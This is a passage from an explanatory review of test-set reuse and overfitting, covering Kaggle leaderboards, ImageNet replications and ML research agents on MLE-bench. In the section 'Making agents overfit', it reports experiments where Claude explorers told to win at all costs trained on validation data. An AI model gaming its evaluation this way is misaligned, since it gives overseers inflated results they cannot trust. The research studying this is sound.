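AMS = √(2[(*s* + *b* + 10) ln(1 + *s*/(*b* + 10)) − *s*]),

where *s* is the weighted number of real decays among those chosen and *b* is the weighted number of false ones. The result estimates how statistically significant a discovery would be. It depends heavily on how many collisions a competitor selects, so a team could keep its model unchanged and simply adjust the cut-off. When Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin's sources plotted the team's score against the share of background events selected, the public curve had a sharp peak that was absent from the private curve. A general difference between the two sets of data would be unlikely to produce such a narrow peak, and the team's own account supplies the explanation.

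Researchers repeatedly resampled the test data from the same competition and found that Gabor Melis's first place was secure. The second and third teams could have changed places, but both were well ahead of the fourth. Melis credited his advantage to careful nested cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the labelled data and keeps the choice of model separate from the final check.

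Bönisch and Losaria describe larger reversals with more mixed causes. In the M5 forecasting competition, entrants predicted daily sales of Walmart products over 28 days. Many leading teams multiplied their forecasts by factors such as 1.02 or 1.05, which improved their public scores. Sales had been higher in June than in May in each of the previous five years, so the adjustment also seemed reasonable for the private period. But June 2016 did not follow that pattern. Some teams in the public top 100 fell sharply, while others that had not used the multipliers rose by 1,000 to 5,000 places.

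Adapting to feedback hurt these teams, but their failure was different from the one in the Higgs challenge. More rows from the public period would not have exposed the multiplier as a mistake, because it did improve forecasts for that period, but the private period was different. The referee had warned of a similar problem, in which tuning to the feedback makes a model more vulnerable to a change in the data.

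Distribution shift probably also explains much of the gap in a competition run by the trading firm Optiver. Public scores approached perfection, while private scores, which came from real stock prices after submissions closed, improved only slightly. In a contest to predict a genetic feature of brain tumours from scans, Bönisch and Losaria blame a shortage of data. The contest had only about 310 samples, and the scores were hardly distinguishable from those of random submissions.

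Across all competitions, Bönisch and Losaria report that public and private scores usually differ by 5–10% of the range of public scores. If public scores ran from 50% to 90% accuracy, a typical difference would be two to four points. This percentage does not measure inflation because it ignores the sign of each difference, so a submission that scored three points higher in private counts the same as one that scored three points lower. A single very low-scoring submission can also widen the range and make the percentage smaller.

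### New test images for old benchmarks

Outside Kaggle, researchers have usually had no private leaderboard to check against. For about a decade, they developed image classifiers by testing them on the same public images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Recht and colleagues therefore made new test sets, with 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could.

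Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Taken alone, these drops look like severe overfitting, but the models finished in nearly the same order as before. The better models also gained more on the new images than on the old ones:

| Benchmark and models compared | Gain on the original images | Gain on the new images |
|---|---|---|
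| CIFAR-10, from an early convolutional network to the best model | 9.9 points | 18.0 points |
| ImageNet, from AlexNet to the model with the highest original score | 26.4 points | 28.2 points |

If years of tuning had mainly fitted the old test images, the later models should have gained less on the new ones. Recht and colleagues instead attributed most of the drop to slightly harder images. For ImageNet, they asked paid workers whether each candidate image matched its label, then made three test sets that differed in how often the workers had accepted the images. All the labels were correct, yet average accuracy was 11.8 points below the original on the hardest set and 2.1 points above it on the easiest.

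Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that even the hardest set was a less faithful copy than it seemed, because the replication's use of workers' acceptance rates to match new images to old ones had introduced a statistical bias. After they remeasured the rates and corrected for the bias, only about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

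Recht and colleagues could not rule out that adaptive overfitting had lowered every model's score on the new data by a similar amount. Testing for this requires new data from exactly the same source as the old, which Kaggle's random splits provide. The average gaps in the Kaggle data are near zero, so a large uniform drop from overfitting is less likely, at least in those competitions.

### Luck among many entrants

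In *AI competitions don't produce useful models* (2019), the radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner raised a different objection, that a winning score can be inflated even if nobody adapts to feedback. He calls this "overfitting of the crowds". He imagines giving 100 people a fair coin each and telling them that eight or more heads in ten flips will prove it is magic. Each person has about a 5% chance of getting that many, so around five will think they have a magic coin, even though nobody cheated or tried twice. Likewise, if 100 teams with equally good models each submit once to a hidden test set, the winner's score will probably overstate how good its model is.

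A better team may not win either. A coin that lands heads 60% of the time has only a 17% chance of producing at least eight heads in ten flips. If its owner competes against 99 people with fair coins, at least one of them will almost certainly get eight or more.

The private leaderboard does not prevent this. If 1,000 teams have models with a true accuracy of 90%, and their errors on 10,000 private rows are independent, the top score will be about 91%. Real models tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the effect, but the winner's score will still be too high on average.

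Oakden-Rayner applied the argument to a contest on finding collapsed lungs in X-rays. The top two entries differed by 0.0014 on a scale from 0 to 1, and he calculated that it would take 920,000 cases to show the difference was real. The competition had about 3,200. Correcting for 500 submissions raised the number needed to 2.6 million. On the actual test set, he could distinguish the winner only from teams in 192nd place or lower. In a pneumonia contest with 3,000 test images, the cutoff was 30th place.

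He later warned that his statistics were wrong, though "wrong in the right direction". One problem is that his sample-size calculations appear to treat the models as if each had been tested on different patients. Competitors are tested on the same cases, so they can be compared using only the cases where they disagree. For two models with about 90% accuracy, detecting a one-point difference with the usual 80% probability takes about 14,000 rows per model if each is tested on different rows. If they share the same rows and exactly one model is right on 4% of them, it takes about 3,100. His ranking cut-offs are therefore probably too pessimistic, but a lead of 0.0014 is still too small to show that one model is better.

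His suggestion that progress on ImageNet in the mid-2010s was mostly crowd overfitting is less well supported. In results that Recht and colleagues had published earlier in 2019, two of the best-known models of that period, VGG-19 and ResNet-152, were 4.1 points apart on the original images and 5.1 points apart on the new ones. If ResNet-152's lead had come from luck with the original images, it would have shrunk on the new ones.

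Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022), in *Machine learning for medical imaging*, strengthened the argument about luck by using real differences between public and private scores. For each of eight Kaggle competitions, they compared the winner gap with the evaluation noise. The winner gap was the difference in performance between the best algorithm and the one at the top-10% mark. The evaluation noise was the spread of differences between algorithms' public and private scores. If the noise is larger than the winner gap, a different sample of patients could easily have changed the order of the top 10%.

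The noise was larger than the winner gap in five of the eight contests, including those on lung cancer, schizophrenia and prostate cancer. In a sixth, the collapsed-lung contest that Oakden-Rayner had criticised, scores fell from public to private by more than the winner gap. Varoquaux and Cheplygina called this overfitting, but noted that such a shift can also come from a difference in the data. Only the contests on Covid-19 and on outlining nerves had a winner gap larger than the noise. The lung cancer contest offered one million dollars, according to Varoquaux in an essay for the OECD, so a large prize did not guarantee a meaningful ranking.

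Small test sets are also common in medical imaging research outside Kaggle. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025) reported a median test set of 500 images in classification studies and 62 in segmentation studies, where a model outlines something in the image. It also found a high probability of false claims that a new method outperforms older ones.

### Who is best, and whose score is too high?

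These criticisms concern rankings, so they are mostly compatible with the results from the 120 competitions. If 500 teams are spread evenly over one percentage point of accuracy, a team whose score shifts by 0.3 points relative to the others through luck will move about 150 places. Luck can move some teams up and others down without changing the average score. Roelofs and colleagues left rank changes out of their analysis because a large reshuffle can happen without any adaptive overfitting.

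The studies also overlap in ways that help reconcile them. The lung cancer and schizophrenia contests are both on Roelofs and colleagues' list of exceptions. Varoquaux and Cheplygina cite the meta-analysis as evidence that overfitting is less of a problem when a test set has at least several thousand rows. The disagreement is over how much the exceptions matter. Someone who wants to know whether ordinary use of a large test set makes it unreliable can reasonably set them aside, but a hospital choosing a model cannot, because it routinely deals with small samples and new patients.

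It is therefore fair to call some human public scores "already overfit", but misleading to say so of most. In popular classification competitions with large, randomly divided test sets, the leading public scores were typically inflated by less than one percentage point of accuracy. That can still affect rankings when hundreds of teams score within a point of each other. Among competitions scored by accuracy, most of the largest gaps between public and private scores came from classroom contests, which MLE-bench leaves out.

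The description fits private scores even less well. Competitors could not adapt to them, so any inflation comes from luck among the highest finishers. Where adaptation to public scores affected private scores, it usually lowered them, as it did for the M5 teams that had trusted their multipliers. The evidence is most limited for forecasting and other regression contests like M5, which the meta-analysis did not cover, and for code competitions, which have largely replaced contests with uploaded predictions since the meta-analysis was published.

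## Why does reusing a test set usually do less harm than theory allows?

In Kaggle's larger classification competitions, luck and tuning typically inflated the leading public scores by less than one percentage point. In theory, an attacker with a thousand submissions and 10,000 public labels can gain ten points. Researchers have proposed several explanations for the difference, each based on a feature of the task or a habit of the people building the models. An agent without those habits might not have the same protection.

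### Similar models make similar mistakes

The majority-vote attack works because its random files are unrelated, so each one's score reveals something new about the labels. Real models mostly fail on the same rows. If two models are both right or both wrong on 99% of a test set's rows, their scores can differ by at most one percentage point. If the first was lucky with these rows, the second was probably lucky too. Submitting the second model therefore adds little chance of a lucky score, but the union bound ignores this overlap and counts it as a full extra chance.

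Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, measured the similarity of 66 ImageNet classifiers. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected for classifiers of the same accuracy with unrelated errors. They then calculated how many models, all fixed in advance, someone could test on 50,000 images and still have a 95% chance that every measured accuracy was within one percentage point of the true accuracy. The standard union bound allows 257,397 models, and taking similarity into account allows about four times as many.

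A fourfold increase in the number of models that can be tested narrows the margin of error for a given number of models by only about 5%, because the error depends on the logarithm of the number of models. Mania and colleagues reached a much higher figure, 100 million models, by assuming that every model gets a group of easy images right and that errors on the rest are independent. That figure is still small compared with the tree of models that an adaptive developer might build, which on 50,000 images has 2.5 billion branches after two scores. They proved that similarity also helps in the adaptive case if a small set of models can stand in for the whole tree, but they did not measure whether real trees meet that condition.

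Their experiment with automated search is closer to what agents do. They ran DARTS, a program that uses earlier results to search for better neural network designs, on CIFAR-10. Twenty of its designs, picked at random, had an average accuracy of 96.8% and matched each other on 97.5% of images. If their errors had been unrelated, they would have matched on about 94%. AIDE usually changes one thing at a time in its best script, so its candidates are probably similar too.

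### More classes leave more wrong answers

An attacker who learns that a guess is wrong can infer the correct label if there are only two classes, but still has 999 possibilities left if there are 1,000.

*The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) proved that the number of submissions an attacker needs to inflate a score slightly grows at least in proportion to the number of classes. Ignoring constants and logarithms, going from two classes to ten multiplies the submissions needed by at least five. For the paper's voting attack, which gives more weight to submissions with higher scores, it multiplies them by about 25.

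The proof assumes that the attacker knows nothing about the labels, but a real competitor usually has a decent model. Feldman and colleagues therefore also attacked ImageNet using a model that was about 75% accurate. They focused on the images the model was least sure about and chose only among its most likely labels. With two candidate labels per image, the 1,000-class problem becomes almost a two-class one. Their best attack gained about three percentage points after 5,000 submissions, while a majority vote on a two-class test set of the same size would gain ten. They thought such an elaborate procedure was unlikely to happen by accident.

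This may help explain why ImageNet has lasted so well, but it can't explain much about Kaggle as a whole, because contests with two classes, such as the Higgs challenge, don't benefit from it.

### Analysts do not use everything they have seen

The majority-vote attacker needs all 1,000 scores to build the final file. *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Zrnic and Hardt, 2019) studies analysts who rely less on their history, and represents an analyst's knowledge as a state that changes with each new score.

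An analyst with a recency bias gives less weight to older results. If each round halves the influence of what came before, a score has less than 0.1% of its original influence after ten rounds. Zrnic and Hardt assumed that knowledge has limited precision, like a number rounded to a few decimal places, so a small enough influence disappears. Only a fixed number of recent scores can then affect the next model, and the error bound grows about as slowly with the number of submissions as it does for models fixed in advance. An analyst with an anchoring bias instead learns less and less from new results. Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, behaves like this when its steps shrink over time. The error also grows slowly for this kind of analyst, as long as the leaderboard adds noise to its scores.

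A short memory alone doesn't prevent overfitting. Zrnic and Hardt showed that an analyst who sees only the last few submissions and their scores may overfit as badly as one who sees them all, because the submissions themselves can carry older information forward, much as an agent's current script contains the results of its earlier choices. AIDE also stores every script with its score and submits the best one, so it doesn't appear to have a recency bias.

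### Good strategies have short descriptions

In *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, Arora and Zhang (2021) objected that nobody could test a claim about researchers' memories, and that the independence assumption in Mania and colleagues' work was hard to verify. They proposed a measure that researchers could calculate for a particular model, the number of bits needed to describe how to build it.

There are at most 2^*b* descriptions of *b* bits. If each one leads to a single model, a union bound over all of them gives an error of order √(*b*/*n*) on *n* test rows. The bound holds however many other models the researchers tried, because it already covers every model with a description of that length.

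This bound would be useless if the description had to list the millions of parameters in a modern neural network. The description can instead be the published training recipe, because a researcher who follows it from new random starting values will get different parameters but about the same accuracy. The recipe's length depends on what its reader already knows, so Arora and Zhang imagined an expert who fell asleep when the test set was created and has just woken up. This expert knows about momentum, an older training technique, so the recipe only has to mention it. Batch normalization came later and may have become popular because it worked well on this test set, so the recipe has to define it, which takes about 100 bits.

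Arora and Zhang needed between 426 and 1,032 bits to describe ResNet-152, an ImageNet model. The number depended on how they counted English text and on whether the sleeping expert already knew the methods of AlexNet, an earlier model. ResNet-152's measured error, the share of images whose correct label was not among its top five guesses, was 4.49%. With 95% confidence, its true error was at most 7.39% using the shortest description and 9.49% using the longest.

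These limits allow the true error to be about twice the measured error, but they are far better than the limits from worst-case theory after years of reuse. Their weak point is the bit count, which depends on judgements about what an expert would have known in 2012.

### Rebuilding an agent's model from a short prompt

No real expert has slept since 2012, but a language-model agent can start again with no memory of a previous run. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, used this to test the short-description explanation directly. They gave three roles to separate copies of Claude Opus, a language model from Anthropic:

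1. The *explorer* edits a training script, trains a model and receives its validation score, for up to several hundred rounds. It cannot see the validation rows.
2. The *compressor* reads the explorer's logs and best script, then describes the strategy in at most 64 or 32 tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
3. The *reproducer* receives that prompt and the training data, and builds a model. It has no access to the validation data, the explorer's code or its logs.

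Information from the explorer's validation scores can reach the reproducer's model only through the prompt. If the explorer's high score came from quirks of particular validation rows, a prompt of a few dozen tokens should not be enough to recreate it.

The eight tasks covered census data, synthetic gene-expression data, the sentiment of film reviews, two image classification datasets, image generation, language modelling and predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. A holdout set that no agent saw provided a final check. Whenever the explorer reached a new best validation score, Bertran and colleagues saved a checkpoint and had it compressed and rebuilt. They counted a checkpoint as reproduced if the explorer's validation result was at most 5% better, in relative terms, than the reproducer's.

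The reproducers passed on 38 of 41 checkpoints with either 32 or 64 tokens. The three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. In a separate test on language modelling, the strategy still worked when compressed to 16 tokens, but performance dropped sharply at eight, when the prompt lost details such as the batch size (how much data the model processes at each training step). The explorers' validation and holdout scores also stayed close on all eight tasks.

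To test whether Claude could have found the same strategies without a prompt, Bertran and colleagues gave reproducers an empty prompt on six of the tasks. These runs did about as well as the explorer's first checkpoint but never came close to the later ones, so the prompts did contain useful information.

Still, the 5% tolerance makes some of the passes easy. On the sentiment task, explorers in a companion experiment finished with 94.3% accuracy. A rebuilt model would need 89.8% to pass against that score, and reproducers with an empty prompt averaged 91.1% on the holdout set. On the census data, a model would need 78.0%, and an empty prompt gave 79.2%. The gene-expression task is a much better test, because a model would need 71.3% to pass against the final score and an empty prompt gave only 61.8%. Reproducers passed on all four of that task's checkpoints.

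### The description-length bound

Once the training data and random seeds are fixed, each message that could reach the reproducer leads to one model, and nobody needs the validation set to work out which. The bound for models fixed in advance therefore applies, with the number of possible messages, *M*, in place of the number of models. For *n* validation rows and a failure probability *δ*, the margin of error is

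*ε* = √(ln(2*M*/*δ*) / 2*n*).

The compressor can choose its message after seeing any number of validation scores, because the bound holds for all the messages at once.

For prompts, the guarantee is weak. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are up to about 100,000^33 prompts of at most 32 tokens. For 5,000 validation rows and 95% confidence, the margin is about 20 percentage points. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose because it counts every meaningless string of tokens as a possible strategy. The bound also covers only the rebuilt model. If the original did equally well, that is evidence its strategy was simple, but the theorem does not guarantee its score.

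### One bit of feedback

Bertran and colleagues obtained a guarantee for the explorer's own models by restricting the feedback it received. The explorer received one bit per model instead of a score, showing whether the model had beaten the best so far. This variant of Blum and Hardt's Ladder sets no minimum margin for a new best and limits the information by stopping after a set number of improvements.

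Suppose the explorer may test 50 models and make at most seven improvements. The first model always counts as an improvement because there is nothing to beat. By the time of improvement *j*, everything the explorer has learned from the validation set is the position of the other *j* − 1 improvements among the 49 later tests. The number of possible patterns is

*N*ⱼ = C(49, *j* − 1),

where C(49, *j* − 1) is the number of ways to choose *j* − 1 items from 49.

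To apply Hoeffding's inequality, imagine running the explorer once for every pattern and feeding it those answers whether or not they are true. Each imaginary run produces a model that does not depend on the validation rows. The real run must match one of the imaginary ones, so a union bound over the patterns covers it. Splitting a 5% failure probability equally among the seven possible improvements gives

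*ε*ⱼ = √(ln(2*N*ⱼ / (0.05/7)) / 2*n*).

With *n* = 5,000 validation rows, the margins are:

| Improvement | Possible patterns | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | ±2.4 points |
| 2nd | 49 | ±3.1 points |
| 4th | 18,424 | ±3.9 points |
| 7th | 13,983,816 | ±4.7 points |

If the explorer saw exact accuracies, each of the first 49 scores could take 5,001 values, and the same argument would give a margin of about 20 points for the last model. The experimenter has to fix both limits in advance, because choosing them after looking at the results would invalidate the bound.

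For classification, Bertran and colleagues replaced Hoeffding's inequality with a sharper one that accounts for the score varying less when accuracy is close to 100%. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the final margin from 4.7 points on either side of the measured accuracy to 2.5 below and 2.0 above. Across the five classification tasks, the margins ranged from about 0.6 to 2.5 points, and validation and holdout scores differed by 0.0 to 1.9 points. On some tasks, the later intervals did not overlap the earlier ones, which is strong evidence that the explorer made real progress.

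With one-bit feedback, the explorer's holdout results were as good as with full scores, or slightly better, on all eight tasks, with three runs per task under each condition. Bertran and colleagues suggest that the agent mostly chooses between strategies whose effects are large enough for a simple "better" or "not better" to be sufficient. Hardt and Recht describe a similar convention among human researchers, who usually publish a model only if it clearly improves on earlier ones. They call this the leaderboard principle and think it explains part of the resistance to overfitting.

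### Making agents overfit

If short descriptions explain why the explorers did not overfit, a result that comes from overfitting should be hard to reproduce. To test this, Bertran and colleagues told explorers to maximise validation accuracy above all else and gave them the labelled validation rows. On some tasks the researchers also made the validation set much smaller, down to 200 images for CIFAR-10, or added wrong labels that an agent could memorise.

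The explorers soon began to train on the validation data. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result in relative terms, for example 90% accuracy on the validation set and less than 82% on the holdout set. Bertran and colleagues then had fresh reproducers rebuild each checkpoint from a prompt of up to 128 tokens. The results were:

| Explorer's checkpoint | Reproduction failed | Reproduction succeeded |
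|---|---|---|
| Overfitted by more than 10% | 38 | 0 |
| Did not | 6 | 58 |

Reproduction therefore failed in every case of severe overfitting and in six other cases. Some of those six may have been milder overfitting, since a reproduction failed if the explorer's validation result was more than 5% better than the reproducer's, while the threshold for overfitting was 10%. The false-alarm rate of about 9% would matter more if overfitting were rare. If only five checkpoints in 100 were overfitted, the test would flag those five and about nine others.

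The test needs no holdout set, which makes it attractive where fresh data are scarce. But training on the validation rows is an extreme form of overfitting, closer to cheating than to relying too heavily on a series of scores. A test with a 5% tolerance would miss the much smaller inflation typical of human competitors on Kaggle.

### From these experiments to Kaggle

The main experiments used validation sets with at least 5,000 rows (or 5 million tokens of text), but many Kaggle tasks provide less data. With 500 rows, the basic formula would give a margin of about 15 points at the seventh improvement. The provoked runs included smaller sets, but Bertran and colleagues also changed the instructions and the access to data, so it is unclear how much the size mattered.

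They also drew the validation and holdout rows at random from the same source. A short description offers no protection when the source changes. In the M5 forecasting competition, the instruction "multiply every forecast by 1.05" would have fitted into a 32-token prompt. A fresh agent given that prompt could have reproduced the gain on the public leaderboard and then failed in June, as everyone else who used the multiplier did.

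Contamination is harder to rule out. Arora and Zhang's expert knows nothing discovered after the test set was created, but Claude was trained on text written long after CIFAR-10 and ImageNet appeared. One of the CIFAR-10 prompts mentions batch normalization, which would take about 100 bits to explain to the expert. Claude may also have memorised some of the data. That could raise validation and holdout scores alike, so a small gap between them does not rule it out. Bertran and colleagues point out that the explorers improved gradually and that very short prompts failed, which would both be unexpected if Claude had already learned the best answer. The gene-expression task is again the most convincing because its data were synthetic. All the agents were also versions of one model, and a compressor and reproducer from different developers might not interpret each other's shorthand as well.

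The main experiments differ most from MLE-bench in the agent's access to validation data. The explorers in those experiments never saw the validation rows, but an MLE-bench agent can read every row and label of its own validation data. Explorers in the provoked runs had this access too, but they were also told to win at all costs. Bertran and colleagues did not test agents with the same access and ordinary instructions.

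## Do agents overfit the validation data they search on?

An MLE-bench agent usually submits the script with its best validation score. In some long runs, agents have submitted worse models after 90 hours than they would have submitted much earlier. Researchers at Meta first blamed this on overfitting, then concluded that the main cause was how the agents scored their own scripts.

### Why the winning score is too high

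The script with the best validation score probably benefited from luck, so its score is too high on average. This bias, called the winner's curse, grows with the number of scripts and the noise in their scores.

Suppose an agent has written one script with a true accuracy of 81% and several rivals with a true accuracy of 80%. It tests them on about 1,000 validation rows, so each score has a standard deviation of 1.25 percentage points. If the scripts' luck is independent, the results are:

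| Rival scripts, all truly 80% accurate | Average score of the luckiest rival | Chance that the agent picks the 81% script |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 71% |
| 4 | 81.3% | 43% |
| 16 | 82.2% | 20% |
| 499 | 83.8% | 2% |

With 499 rival scripts, the agent will almost certainly submit one that scores nearly 84% on the validation data but is really 80% accurate. That is only one point below the true accuracy of the best script. A real search also finds better scripts as it continues, so searching longer can raise or lower the true accuracy of the final choice.

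Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the average bias when the candidates differ in quality:

bias = *κ* · *e*² / √(*s*² + *e*²)

Here *e* is the standard deviation of the luck that candidates do not share, and *s* is the standard deviation of their true accuracies. The factor *κ* is the expected maximum of a set of standard normal draws, one per candidate, which is 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for 16. With 16 equally good candidates and *e* = 1.25 points, the bias is 2.2 points. If *s* is 2.5 points instead, the bias falls to 1.0 point because more of the winner's lead comes from higher true accuracy.

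The formula leaves out luck that all the scripts share, such as easy validation rows, because shared luck does not affect the ranking. Similar scripts share most of their luck, so the bias can be small. Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, recorded every candidate's score in a short automated search over standard models. The selection bias grew with the number of candidates but reached only 0.27 percentage points of accuracy, about a fifth of what a common formula that assumes independent errors predicted.

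Small validation sets can produce much larger biases. Hu and Tang had language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as solving maths problems, and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a fixed set of items. With 16 items, the final score on that set was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 held-out items. With 256 items, it was 1 to 5 points higher.

A candidate that wins by luck may also hold back the rest of the search, because later candidates have to beat its inflated score. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. They found some signs of it, but drawing new items every round did not improve the final result in the one setting where they tried it.

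### Overtuning in ordinary model tuning

Researchers have long used software to search for good hyperparameters, the settings that someone has to choose before training a model. The software tries many configurations and keeps the one with the best validation score, much as AIDE does with scripts. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, studied how often this leads to a worse choice. They define overtuning as

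the true error of the current choice − the lowest true error of any choice so far,

where each "choice" is a configuration that had the best validation score at some point in the search.

Suppose a search starts with a configuration with a 20% error rate, moves to one with 15%, and finishes on one with 16%. The overtuning is one percentage point, a fifth of the earlier five-point improvement. If the search had finished at 21%, worse than where it started, Schneider and colleagues would call the overtuning severe.

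Overtuning occurs only if the search replaces a configuration with one that performs worse on new data. This is different from the generalization gap, because a validation score can be ten points too high and do no harm if the best configuration still ranks first.

Schneider and colleagues reanalysed seven collections of tuning runs with both validation and test results. They excluded about 38.5% of the runs from their relative measure because tuning had barely improved the test result. They found no overtuning in about 60% of the remaining runs and severe overtuning in about 10%. One collection had almost no overtuning, while others had some in more than half of their runs.

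They also examined 14,400 random searches of 500 configurations each, on datasets with 500 to 5,000 rows. The odds of overtuning rose as the search went on and then levelled off. Having 5,000 rows instead of 500 cut the odds by about 47%. Cross-validation also helped. The five-fold version divides the data into five parts and uses each part once as the validation set. Repeating this five times with different divisions cut the odds by about 38% compared with a single validation set.

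Unlike random search, an agent uses earlier scores to choose what to try next. Schneider and colleagues compared random search with two forms of Bayesian optimization, which also do this. The Bayesian methods were slightly more likely to overtune but lost less when they did, and one found configurations with better test results. Adapting to validation scores can therefore be worth the extra risk of overtuning.

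### How many medals agents lose

Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, measured the problem in agents. The team, based mainly at Meta, rebuilt AIDE and designed three agents with improved prompts. The agents differ in how they choose which script to work on next:

- The greedy agent always takes the script with the best validation score.
- The tree-search agent sometimes returns to less promising scripts, in case they lead somewhere better.
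- The evolutionary agent keeps a population of scripts, favours the better ones and sometimes combines two.

Toledo and colleagues ran the four agents on MLE-bench's 22 easiest competitions, with one graphics processor and 24 hours per attempt. Each agent scored its scripts by five-fold cross-validation and submitted the one with the highest score. With the language model DeepSeek R1, medal rates ranged from about 40% for AIDE to about 47% for the tree-search agent.

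Over the 24 hours, AIDE's medal rate would have kept rising if its validation scores had been its test scores, but its actual rate levelled off and even fell slightly. In 90-hour runs, the tree-search agent's medal rate began to fall after about 50 hours. The greedy agent with the improved prompts reached about 53% before it also declined.

To measure how much agents could gain from a better choice of final script, Toledo and colleagues picked the script with the best *test* score from each finished search. This oracle selection raised medal rates by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the agent. For two agents, also using test scores to guide the search brought no further benefit.

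Because the test labels stayed hidden in the standard runs, this gap lowers the agents' grades. The overfitting therefore reduces the reported medal rates rather than inflating them.

However, better selection would probably recover less than 9 to 13 points. An oracle that chooses among many scripts by test score favours those that were lucky on the test rows, so the winner's curse inflates its score too. If 499 scripts were all 80% accurate and the test set had 1,000 rows, the oracle's pick would score nearly 84% on average, but no selection rule could raise the agent's true accuracy above 80%.

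The oracle gap is also weak evidence of overfitting. Any noise in the validation scores creates one, even if the agent wrote all its scripts before seeing a score. The falling medal rates in the long runs are better evidence, because they show agents replacing good choices with worse ones.

Toledo and colleagues recovered much of the loss by taking the three scripts with the best validation scores and counting whichever did best on the test set, which raised the medal rate by about 10 points. Human competitors on Kaggle have a smaller version of this advantage, since they can select two submissions.

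### Taking the grading away from the agent

In those experiments, every script measured its own performance, and a language model read the score from the printed output. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) suspected in *AIRA2* that this scoring method was the real problem. A script could get a lucky split of the data, the language model could misread the output, or a bug could produce a false score.

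One example comes from a competition to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, or whether they would tie. An agent's script stored the outcomes as text but gave the scoring function the numbers 0, 1 and 2 as the possible labels. The function failed to match them and returned an error of zero, a perfect score, whatever the script predicted. An agent that trusted this score would treat the script as its best for the rest of the run.

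A longer search has more chances to find a script like this. *The Little Scientist* (2026) reports a similar effect without any search. A language model wrote many programs for finding patterns in DNA, each in a single attempt. The experimenters then took larger and larger samples of these programs and picked the top scorer in each on a small test. As the samples grew, the chosen program's score on a fuller benchmark went down, because the experimenters increasingly picked one program that did very well on the small test and badly on the benchmark. In another pool with no such outlier, larger samples helped until the benefit levelled off.

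AIRA2, the agent that Hambardzumyan and colleagues built, therefore does not score its own work. Their protocol works as follows:

1. Before the search, they randomly divide the labelled data into 80% for training, 10% for guiding the search and 10% for the final choice. The division is the same for every script and every run.
2. The agent sees the labels of the training part only.
3. When it finishes a script, a separate program runs it and scores it on the search part. The agent receives the score.
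4. After the search ends, the program chooses the script that did best on the final 10%, which played no part in the search.

This costs the agent a fifth of its training data, because it does not retrain the chosen model on all the labels before submitting.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested AIRA2 on 30 MLE-bench competitions, mostly of medium difficulty, with three runs per competition and eight GPUs per run. They compared it with a version whose scripts split the data and reported their own scores.

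| Search time | Percentile rank with the protocol | Percentile rank without it | Medal rate with the protocol | Medal rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 59.9 | 43.4 | 38.9% | 29.7% |
| 24 hours | 71.8 | 56.8 | 57.8% | 46.5% |
| 72 hours | 76.0 | 56.3 | 61.1% | 47.5% |

By these figures, the protocol improved the percentile rank by 15.0 points at 24 hours and 19.7 at 72 hours. The paper's text, citing a graph of the experiment, gives gains of 13.0 and 18.4 points. Either way, the gains are large compared with the standard error of each average, which is about four points.

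### Was it overfitting or noise?

Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that evaluation noise caused the "overfitting" in earlier work. Their main evidence comes from the final 10% of the data, which was not used in the search. If AIRA2 had overfitted the search data, choosing the final script by its score on that data should have worked noticeably worse than choosing by its score on the unseen 10%. The difference was marginal, and test results kept improving over 72 hours with either method. The chosen script also came within about four percentile points of the oracle's choice.

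This is good evidence that AIRA2 did not seriously overfit a fixed, hidden validation set in three days. It is weaker evidence about what went wrong in earlier agents, because the comparison changed several things at once. The protocol fixed the data split, hid the validation labels, moved scoring outside the agent, and added separate data for the final choice. Any of the first three could account for most of the gain. For example, hiding the labels also stops a script from training on its own validation rows, which would be a direct form of overfitting.

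The timing supports the noise explanation. Overfitting through repeated use of the same data should build up during a run, whereas faulty scores could do damage from the start. The version without the protocol was already 16.5 percentile points behind after three hours. It then mostly stagnated, losing half a point between 24 and 72 hours while its medal rate rose by one point.

A fixed split also removes some noise from comparisons between scripts, because every script is scored on the same rows. If two scripts are each about 80% accurate and only one of them is correct on 5% of the rows, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.7 points on a shared set of 1,000 rows, compared with 1.8 points on separate sets of that size.

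But changing the division can also help. Schneider and colleagues studied tuning runs that drew a new division for every configuration. Overall, this raised the odds of overtuning by about 4%, but in searches that used a single validation set and the ranking measure ROC AUC, it lowered them by about 23%, and the final models did better on test data. If the rows keep changing, a configuration cannot keep winning just by suiting one particular set of them. This result makes it less likely that inconsistent divisions alone held back the earlier agents, and bugs and misread scores may have mattered more.

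The disagreement is partly about words, because an agent that chooses a script for its lucky score is overfitting to noise. The practical question is whether agents need more reliable scoring or more validation data, and results from other experiments with outside scoring mostly favour reliable scoring. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) used AIRA2's protocol with an older agent on 20 research tasks. They found very little difference between choosing the final script by validation score and choosing it by test score. They also had language models choose the final script after reading the top candidates' code and validation scores, but this did not beat taking the best validation score. Several of the researchers also worked on AIRA2, so this is not a fully independent check.

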